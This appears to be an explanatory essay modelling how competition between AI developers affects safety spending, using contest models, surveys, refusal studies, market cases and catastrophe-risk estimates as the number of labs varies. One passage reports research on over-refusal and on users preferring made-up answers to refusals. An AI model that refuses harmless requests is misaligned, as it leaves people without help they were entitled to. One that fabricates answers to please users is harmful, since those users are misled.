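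β + γ/2

where β is the growth of the market and γ is decisiveness. The second term is r(1 − p) again, for a firm with half the market. A firm wants to continue as long as this gain exceeds the risk of disaster in the next unit of progress, so a steeper market makes it tolerate more danger.

In an illustrative example, β = 0.3 and the risk starts at 0.2 per unit of progress and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop once the accumulated probability of disaster reaches 22 percent. At γ = 1, where a lead of one unit brings 73 percent of the market, they stop at 78 percent in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute. The extra risk does not come from secrecy, because each firm in this example can see immediately when the other stops.

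### A toy model of safety and capability

How much safety is left once every firm has responded to these prices? The following model is an illustration and not a published result. Each of n firms has one unit of resources and puts s into safety and 1 − s into capability. It avoids a private accident with probability s, and if it does, it earns its market share. Its expected payoff is

s · (1 − s)ʳ / [(1 − s₁)ʳ + … + (1 − sₙ)ʳ]

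Moving a small amount ε from capability to safety raises the firm's chance of survival by the fraction ε/s and lowers its market share by the fraction r(1 − p)ε/(1 − s). The two effects balance when

s = 1 / (1 + r(1 − p))

and since equal firms each have a share of 1/n, they choose

s = 1 / (1 + r(n − 1)/n)

Each of three firms puts 0.75 of its resources into safety at r = 0.5, 0.60 at r = 1, 0.23 at r = 5 and 0.07 at r = 20. As r grows without limit, safety goes to zero. The firms have equal shares in every case, so none gains an advantage from the safety it gives up. Allowing for accidents, each firm expects to earn 20 percent of the market at r = 1 but less than 8 percent at r = 5.

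A lead changes this, especially when decisiveness is high. Suppose one of the three firms gets twice as much capability from the same resources. At r = 1, it takes 46 percent of the market and chooses a safety level of 0.65, while its rivals choose 0.58. At r = 5, it takes 73 percent and chooses 0.43, almost twice the level it would choose without the lead, while its rivals choose 0.19.

The toy model assumes that survival rises linearly with safety spending, although the first precautions are probably the most effective. Safety still drops sharply if survival instead equals the square root of s, with each of three equal firms surviving 65 percent of the time at r = 1 and 36 percent at r = 5. A firm in the model also gains nothing when a rival has an accident, whereas a real firm would pick up some of the rival's customers. The model also assumes that nobody pays extra for a safe product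 and that an accident at one firm never harms the others. This last assumption matters a great deal once several firms deploy dangerous systems.

The model's least realistic assumption may be that market size does not depend on capability. If the three firms could sign a binding agreement, they would put nearly everything into safety and sell almost useless products for the same $30 billion. The model can show how competition reduces safety, but it can't determine how much safety would be best.

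### The winner-take-all benchmark

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, regardless of the losing teams' levels, and otherwise causes a disaster.

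A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team does not care who wins. Enmity has the same role as the gap between first and second prize in a tournament. If the winner shared its gains with the others, e would fall, but the smallest lead would still decide who won.

When µ is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. With three teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know:

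- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 0.67, and the risk is 33 percent.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/3, and the risk is 50 percent.
- If all capabilities are public, the risk is 53 percent.

In the public case, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and would prefer a 30 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the second team could overtake it only by giving up all safety. A close race is extremely dangerous because a small lead leaves little room for safety, even though the more capable team always wins.

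When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, so a reckless winner emerges only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner emerges if the top two teams are close. The difference in risk becomes very large when capability matters more. At µ = 10, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give a risk of 0.7 percent with private information and 14 percent with public information. Private information can carry the higher risk when both enmity and µ are low. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 81 percent with private information and 75 percent with public.

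Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the certain victory with a logit rule for two states, with decisiveness m. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the model implies a safety level of

2 / (m · e)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. At e = 0.9, the states choose full safety up to about m = 2.2, then 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. At m = 6, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always rises with decisiveness when information is absent or private, unless the risk is zero. When information is public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck.

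They also find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, the order reverses at m = 6. A state that sees a close rival has less reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves its odds, and two states that see a wide gap between them both face less pressure to do so. Publishing capability test results could therefore make a winner-take-all race more dangerous but a less decisive contest safer.

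Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with predictable research, such as improvements to an existing technology. Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to move faster. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased enmity and urgency.

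### The safety tax

For Armstrong and colleagues, one unit of safety always costs one unit of score. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager let the exchange rate vary. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ), with the results

performance = B · Xₚ^β

safety = A · Xₛ^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The safety tax is the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one, and θ measures how quickly that tax grows as performance improves. At θ = 1, a one percent improvement in performance lowers the safety odds by one percent unless the developer spends more on safety. At θ = 0, better performance does not make safety harder to achieve.

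The contest has r = 1 in performance and therefore r = β in compute. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or not.

Cheaper compute has two opposing effects on safety, because developers buy more of it for both safety and performance. If both amounts double, the safety odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and initial odds of 9 to 1 (a 10 percent risk), the risk falls to 8.5 percent if θ = 0.5 but rises to 11.7 percent if θ = 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it.

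This condition does not depend on the number of developers or the cost of a disaster. It would not depend on decisiveness either if the model allowed decisiveness to vary, because at any given level of safety, a lower price raises both uses of compute in the same proportion. Decisiveness would still affect how safe the developers are. For two developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, A = 10, B = 1 and a disaster cost of half the prize, the equations give a 20 percent probability of disaster at r = 1, and 26 percent if the odds of winning instead depend on the square of performance (r = 2).

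A small compute subsidy for only one developer can reduce safety, but a large enough one can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. This depends on the prize being fixed, since a developer that valued better performance for its own sake would continue to spend on it.

With smaller subsidies, the effect on safety depends on which developer receives the subsidy. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the subsidy halves the recipient's compute price. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing the stronger developer increases safety the most, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on it. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is best.

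Even helping the developer that fears a disaster more can reduce overall safety, because its less worried rival may cut corners to keep up and the cautious developer may be unable to offset the added risk. In some cases it is safer to subsidize the less cautious developer. That developer then feels less pressure to race, and the more cautious one is reluctant to sacrifice much safety in response.

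Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager checked their results numerically at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them, so exceptions are possible. The larger obstacle to using these results is that nobody has a good estimate of θ for advanced AI. Their paper cites a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scaled similarly with model size. But keeping a highly capable system under control may be much harder than training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers, and the tax could rise steeply between the two.

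A more recent model gives a different condition for when extra resources help. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner on average. They can lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, but they raise it once the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms themselves. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms still race because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether they took part or not.

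## Safety that attracts customers and safety that slows development

So far customers have cared only about capability. Real customers also care whether a product makes expensive mistakes or leaks their files, and a developer can win business by avoiding these problems. To allow for this, let customers respond to perceived quality,

q = x · v

where x is capability and v is a multiplier for the safety that customers can observe. If v is 1.03, customers like the product as much as they would like one with 3 percent more capability and no visible safety. The market then divides according to qʳ instead of xʳ.

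Suppose a precaution lowers capability by c percent and raises v by g percent. For small changes, a developer with market share p gains about

r · p(1 − p) · (g − c)

percentage points of share. The precaution therefore raises its share if g is larger than c, meaning that customers must value the visible safety more than the capability they give up for it.

Decisiveness doesn't affect which precautions pass this test, only how much money depends on the result. For three equal developers that divide $30 billion a year, the approximate changes in annual revenue are:

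| r (in capability) | Visible precaution (g = 3%, c = 1%) | Hidden precaution (g = 0, c = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$133 million | −$67 million |
| 5 | +$667 million | −$333 million |
| 20 | +$2.7 billion | −$1.3 billion |

A steep market rewards visible safety and punishes hidden safety, both more strongly than a gentle one does. A small extension of the earlier toy model shows where this leads. Let each of three equal firms divide its resources between capability, visible safety and hidden safety. Hidden safety equals the firm's chance of avoiding a private accident, and perceived quality is capability times the square root of visible safety. In equilibrium the firms choose:

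| r | Capability | Visible safety | Hidden safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | 17% |
| 20 | 63% | 32% | 5% |

Someone who measured only visible safety would conclude that fiercer competition had made these firms safer. Customers' interest in visible safety also draws resources away from hidden safety. At r = 5, the firms put 17 percent into hidden safety, but they would put in 23 percent if customers ignored safety.

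### Which precautions pass the test

Real precautions differ in whom they protect and in how much a customer can see:

| Precaution | Who benefits | What a customer can check | Likely effect on market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors on ordinary tasks | The customer | A lot, through use | Rises |
| Protecting the customer's data from leaks and misuse | The customer | Little without a guarantee | Rises if the guarantee is credible |
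| Refusing harmful requests | Mostly other people | The refusal, immediately | Usually falls |
| Longer testing before release | Customers and the public | The delay, but hardly the benefit | Usually falls |
| Work against rare catastrophes | Everyone | Almost nothing | Falls by the full cost |

Reliability attracts customers so clearly that developers would work on it even if nobody called it safety. Customers also see refusals but mostly dislike them, so g can be negative for refusals.

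Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. Language models vary their answers at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request in one conversation and grants a nearly identical one in another, and Kireyev compared what users did next. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. These are mostly old models, and someone who abandons a conversation may well return the next day. Kireyev also cites a 2025 study by Pasch, in which refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate in head-to-head votes from 36 to 8 percent.

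How a model refuses affects how users react. In the experiment *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised users' satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, users were slightly happier overall with an assistant that never refused, and they preferred made-up answers to refusals. Perceived quality can therefore rise as reliability falls, at least until users discover the mistakes.

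Over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, drives customers away without protecting anyone, so competition gives developers a good reason to fix it. But the easiest fix is to refuse less of everything, including harmful requests, and the customers who make those requests will not complain.

### Why customers underpay

More than 60 percent of business buyers pay for some form of trial before a purchase, according to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*. Trials are good at revealing common faults. If a model fails once in 100 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it fails once in 10,000 tasks, the same trial has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, and if it fails once in a million, the chance is 99.9 percent. Buyers therefore can't use such a trial to tell a developer that removes the rarest failures from a rival that does not.

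Buyers who can't tell a safer product from a less safe one have no reason to pay more for the safer one. Suppose a precaution is worth 4 percent of capability to a customer who knows about it. If customers' judgments reflect only a tenth of that value, then g, in the notation above, is 0.4 percent, and the developer won't give up 1 percent of capability for the precaution.

Better information does not make selfish customers pay the full value of a precaution that also protects other people. Suppose a precaution prevents $8 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. It is worth $1 to each customer, so a developer with 100 million selfish but perfectly informed customers could charge them at most $100 million in total for it. The developer would probably collect less, because a customer who switches to a cheaper, less careful rival is still protected as long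 as enough others stay.

### What buyers say they pay for

Surveys show that companies have a strong interest in security, mainly their own. When the research firm Futurum asked about criteria for choosing an AI supplier, 52 percent of respondents named technical expertise, 51 percent data handling and privacy controls, and 45 percent price. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* of 306 executives also found that buyers prioritize security and integration with their other systems. Respondents don't have to act on these answers, however, and none of the criteria concerns harm to outsiders.

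Choice experiments are somewhat better evidence because they force people to trade safety against money. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. Their choices implied that they valued a guarantee that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, answers free of sponsored content at $6.46, and a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97. When conversations were highly sensitive, the value of avoiding human readers rose to $15.24. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38 percent.

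These are large amounts for a product that is often free, but people have done much less to get such protection in practice. More than 80 percent of the users worried about how companies use their data, yet only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing predicted this behavior better than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) likewise found that privacy concern did not predict whether people would pay a monthly fee for an AI service, but trust in AI did.

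Trust alone doesn't determine market share either. Among people who ranked both companies' products, 59 percent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, but 58 percent of Zou's sample used ChatGPT as their main assistant and 7 percent used Claude. Of those who knew Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. Either using Claude builds trust in it or people who already trust Claude are more likely to use it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. If use builds trust, companies earn it mostly through qualities that people notice in daily use.

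The most encouraging result for hidden safety comes from *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), which reports an experiment where participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to what the label was worth to them. People can evidently pay a sensible price for a precaution they can't inspect if someone credible vouches for it. But the label removed all risk, and participants could easily calculate their losses from a leak, neither of which is true of a dangerous AI system.

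### When caution won customers, and when it didn't

In February 2026 the Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen safeguards on military uses of Claude. OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a deal worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026). The safeguards limited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so they mainly protected people other than the customer.

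Many consumers took Anthropic's side. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic said more than a million people were signing up each day, although the company was also losing partnerships with defense contractors. At $20 a month, about 830,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year would bring in as much as the whole Pentagon deal.

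This is evidence that some people will change products over harm to others. But few precautions are front-page news and easy to understand, as this dispute was. Claude had also already entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign, according to 9to5Mac. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

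Later figures show no lasting collapse at OpenAI. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT was losing ground to Google's Gemini but still had more than a billion monthly users. ChatGPT's share of app users had already fallen from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. ChatGPT remained far ahead in visits. In September 2026 it had a record 61 billion on the web and in its app, more than 81 percent of the total for six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The boycott did not stop ChatGPT from growing, though it may have slowed that growth.

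The opposite case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users were using it to generate sexualized images of real women and minors, which drew worldwide criticism and attention from regulators. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported that Grok's share of the US market nevertheless rose from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January. It had gained about 1.1 points a month over the previous eleven months, so growth sped up during the scandal. Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged just as the news broke. Monthly users of Grok's features rose from 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million by the end of March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026).

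Some newcomers may have wanted the image feature, while others were probably curious or would have come anyway. The scandal did not cost Grok enough users to outweigh the gains. The people in the images bore the harm, and they had no say in which chatbot others used.

Together, the two cases make it hard to say whether safety attracts customers. Publicity increased downloads in both. Consumers rewarded a company for a refusal that they could understand and that didn't affect their own use, since the restricted uses were military. Refusing to generate images does limit what users can do, and in that case the less cautious product did well.

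### When the customer is another company

Many buyers of AI models are companies that build their own products on them. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers wrong legal advice will suffer for it, even if another company trained the model. Such clients have a reason, which ordinary users may lack, to demand safety.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing client firms. The provider first decides how much safety training data to collect. It then bargains with each client over fees, the clients add safety data of their own, and finally they compete for customers. Accidents cost the clients money through lost reputation or penalties. A client's cost per unit of output is

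a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the client's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data is less useful for the client's particular task, and β describes how quickly accidents decline with more data. The constant a covers costs that no amount of data can remove, and b is the avoidable part.

Each client tops up the provider's work until total safety reaches a target,

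(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price of the client's data and A is the sensitivity of its profit to its own costs. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. Those sales are a gain for the client but not for the industry as a whole, so clients generally aim for more safety than would maximize the industry's profit. With three clients that sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, the formulas give a target about 1.5 times the industry's ideal. Adding clients lowers A because each one has less profit to protect. With ten clients instead of three, each one's target is about a third lower, though still above the industry's ideal.

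The provider has a weaker incentive because it gains from safety only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the clients. With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit, as long as the clients still add their own. While they do, final safety stays at the clients' target, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the product more dangerous.

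Tsoy's model is much more optimistic than the toy model, mainly because it assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful (c = 0 in the terms used above). It also leaves out catastrophic risks. An extension suggests that additional AI providers would change fees but not safety. However, clients in that extension choose their provider before anyone invests in safety, so a provider can't use safety to attract them.

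### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that moves first and a client that then adds to the provider's work, as in Tsoy's model. But the paper finds that a rule covering only the client can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two companies, a provider and its client, split it equally. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875. The provider can't leave the work to the client, because the client would still add only 0.25.

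Now a regulator requires the client to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The provider can stop working on safety, since the client must now do everything. The client complies because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter.

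For these quadratic costs, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the client backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The harmful floors lie below the level the companies would have reached anyway. A floor above that level can't backfire in this sense, although one that is too strict may drive the client out of the market.

Safety floors on both companies can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the client 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each would have liked the other to do more, but neither could trust the other's promise, so companies have a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

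Tsoy finds no backfiring because the clients in Tsoy's model top up safety to a fixed target, making up for whatever the provider leaves out. In the other model, clients add a fixed amount, so the provider's neglect reaches the final product unless a rule forces clients to compensate. The first assumption suits problems such as rude or off-topic answers, which a client can fix with its own filters and training. The second seems more accurate for flaws deep inside a model, which a client may be unable to find or repair, so a rule that covers only clients is a poor way to control those flaws.

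### Making hidden safety count

Disclosure works by raising g, the fraction of a precaution's value that reaches customers' judgments. The precaution that lowers capability by 1 percent would be worth 4 percent to a fully informed customer, so it benefits the developer once g exceeds a quarter. If an independent audit raises g to a half, the precaution increases perceived quality by a net 1 percent. Because 60 percent of users don't know their assistant's policy on training data, even simple disclosure could have a noticeable effect on privacy.

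An audit has to measure the right thing, however, because firms in the extended toy model move resources towards whatever customers can see, including a published safety score. If the score reflects how often a model gives offensive answers, developers will improve it partly by taking resources from work it leaves out. Even with an audit, customers will not pay much for the safety of strangers.

Liability charges the developer for harm to others, so a precaution saves it money even if customers can't see it. How large the charge must be depends on the contest's decisiveness, r. The developer in the earlier example earns $10 billion a year from a third of the market, and its hidden precaution lowers capability by one percent and the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. At r = 1 the precaution costs $67 million, and the threat of losing a year's earnings is enough to justify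 it. At r = 5 it costs $333 million, so an accident would have to cost the developer more than $33 billion. Lost earnings would account for $10 billion of that, and courts would have to impose the other $23 billion or so. At r = 20 they would have to impose more than $120 billion. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt the developer, raising them further doesn't deter it more.

The effect of liability on safety also depends on whether the liability is new or only transferred. Tsoy shows that if a regulator moves existing liability from clients to the provider, safety stays the same, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. New liability makes avoidable accidents more expensive, but it also makes the business less profitable, so the company has less to protect. If it raises the cost of avoidable accidents by 50 percent and reduces the profit margin by 10 percent, the incentive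 to invest in safety grows by 35 percent. If it reduces the margin by 40 percent instead, the incentive shrinks by 10 percent. Liability therefore works best for accidents that a careful company can prevent.

When the potential harm is too large for any company to pay for, a minimum standard has an advantage over disclosure and damages. If every developer must give up the same one percent of capability, none loses customers to a rival, however strongly market share depends on capability. Subsidies for safety work would also help, but taxpayers would pay for them. A standard, however, needs inspectors who can detect violations, and Tsoy's favorable results for standards assume perfect enforcement. The harder a precaution is to observe, the more a developer gains by only pretending to comply. At r = 20, a developer that kept one percent of capability this way would gain $1.3 billion a year.

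## More developers, total spending and catastrophe risk

The examples so far have mostly had three developers. Governments influence that number when they block a merger or pay for a national laboratory, so it is worth knowing whether a more crowded industry is a more dangerous one. In the basic contest, another rival makes each firm spend less and the industry as a whole spend more. At r = 1 and a prize of 100, the earlier formula for total spending, r(n − 1)V/n, gives:

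| Firms | Each spends | Together they spend | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Total spending rises with the number of firms because an extra dollar takes market share partly from rivals and partly from what the firm's own earlier spending had won. The portion taken from the firm itself falls from half with two firms to a tenth with ten, so competing becomes more attractive relative to the share each firm already has.

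The last column matters most for safety. Each firm's profit is inversely proportional to the square of the number of firms, so a developer with nine rivals has very little left to spend on precautions that customers don't pay for.

### The cost of entry

High profits make more firms want to enter. In *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002), firms decide in turn whether to pay a fixed entry cost, and those that pay then compete as usual. For an AI developer, the entry cost would be the money it needs for chips and staff before it has anything competitive to sell.

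Suppose entry costs 10. At r = 1, three firms enter, because each keeps 11.1 from the contest, while a fourth firm would reduce that to 6.25, less than the cost of entry. Together, the three spend 66.7 on competing and 30 on entry, almost the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley show that this is typical. When four firms compete at r = 1, they spend 75 on the contest and at least 91 including entry costs. As the cost of entry falls towards zero, the total approaches 100.

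This weakens the earlier argument that low decisiveness leaves developers with money for safety. With three developers, a fall in r from 1 to 0.5 doubles what each keeps, from 11.1 to 22.2. But if entry costs 10, these profits attract two more developers. Each of the five then keeps 12, or 2 after the cost of entry, compared with 1.1 for each of the three at r = 1. Entry has removed nearly all the extra money and increased the number of developers from three to five.

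Markets with a strong leader are an exception. If one firm is twice as efficient as every other, competitive spending never exceeds 75, however many weaker rivals join. The leader always has at least half the market and keeps at least 25 after its own spending.

### When every developer deploys

In a shared market, several systems are in use at once, and any of them might cause a disaster. If each of three developers has an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 2.97 percent. For sharing the market to be safer than a race in which only the winner deploys, each of the three must therefore be less than about a third as likely to cause a disaster as the winner would be.

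In the earlier toy model, each firm divides its resources between safety and capability, and its chance of avoiding an accident equals the fraction it puts into safety. Now let any accident destroy the market for everyone. The firms make the same choices as before, because rivals' accidents reduce a firm's expected payoff by the same proportion whatever it does itself. The probability of catastrophe is then:

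| Firms | r = 1, one deploys | r = 1, all deploy | r = 5, one deploys | r = 5, all deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 56% | 71% | 92% |
| 3 | 40% | 78% | 77% | 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | over 99.9% |

Three firms that share a market can be much more careful than three firms that race, yet leave the public no safer. At r = 1, firms sharing a market each choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance that at least one of the three fails is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. At r = 5, three racing firms each choose only 0.23, but if only the winner deploys, the risk is 77 percent.

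Extra rivals also make each firm slightly less careful, but most of the added risk comes from the number of systems. If five firms were each as careful as firms are when there are only two, the risk at r = 1 would still be 87 percent. The number of systems therefore accounts for 31 of the 39 percentage points by which the risk rises between two firms and five.

All of these percentages are far too high to be forecasts, and the comparison between 78 and 77 percent depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong.

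One assumption is that failures are independent. Developers use similar training methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so a flaw that defeats one developer's precautions could defeat everyone's. Suppose that half the time a common cause decides whether all three systems fail or none does, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each developer still has a 40 percent risk, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 78 to 59 percent. If failures always had a common cause, it would be 40 percent. The average number of failures stays at 1.2 out of three in every case. Correlation therefore reduces the expected harm if a single failure would destroy everything, but if each failure does its own limited damage, the expected harm is the same and is concentrated in fewer, larger disasters.

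The other assumption is that danger comes from a developer deploying a system. If it comes from the amount of use, such as the number of people who ask a model for help with a weapon, dividing the same customers among three equally careful developers does not add risk, and the risk at r = 1 stays at 40 percent. If it comes from building a powerful system at all, the developers that lose a race also add risk. The race at r = 5 then carries a 99 percent risk, and the shared market is safer than the race.

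### Gan's race between labs

Gan studies how the number of labs affects their speed. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Greater capability and faster progress both increase the danger, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from each. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

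Each lab keeps some value if there is no catastrophe, and also has a chance of a commercial prize. That chance follows the logit rule, applied to the dates when labs finish the takeoff period. A head start of a month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and one of a year by about 2.5. As in the earlier raffles, the chance can also represent a share of a divided market. Because every lab adds to the danger, the model fits a market in which they all deploy.

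Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means more months of exposure to each dangerous system. Let M be the net amount by which one more month of delay at every lab would lower the industry's cumulative hazard. A lab agrees to wait another month only if

M ≥ nδ + κ(n − 1)φ

where n is the number of labs, κ is the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates, and φ is the fraction of the labs' combined stakes that the prize makes up. δ is the monthly discount rate, for which Gan uses the letter r.

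A lab that waits a month loses δ because its earnings come later, and κφ(n − 1)/n because its odds get worse. It removes only its own part of the hazard, M/n. Setting the losses equal to this reduction and multiplying by n gives the formula. With three labs, δ = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and φ = 0.5, the hurdle is the 8.3 points mentioned earlier. For a common rule, the hurdle is only δ.

More labs raise the hurdle for two reasons. Each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard, and each has more rivals to take the prize from. The results are:

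| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth lab changes nothing, since four already put everything except their fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research.

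The table leaves out how risk accumulates when several labs deploy systems. Gan assumes that an industry moving at a given speed is equally dangerous whether it has two labs or five, so the rise from 53 to 81 percent comes entirely from the labs' incentives. In an alternative version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Gan's formula for that case gives hurdles of 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 points for two, three, four and five labs. Beyond three labs, each has slightly less reason to hurry because it has less to win. Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five because the number of dangerous systems grows.

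### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Racing labs differ from labs under a common rule in two ways. They compete for the prize, and each counts only its own third of the hazard its speed creates. Gan calls the second difference the hazard externality and estimates how much each difference contributes by removing one at a time.

If the prize becomes a lottery that ignores arrival dates, labs cut research to 0.33 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. The common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If we first make each lab count all the hazard from its own research, labs use 3.1 percent of compute for research, and the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts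 for 65 percent of the gap.

The order matters because the two problems multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, were three times as large.

The 75 percent is an input that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 18 months and the three companies. With 25 percent instead, the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the contest explains 69 percent of it if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, for an average of 44 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate should therefore worry less about how steeply the market rewards a lead and more about the fact that labs don't bear the harm they might do to one another.

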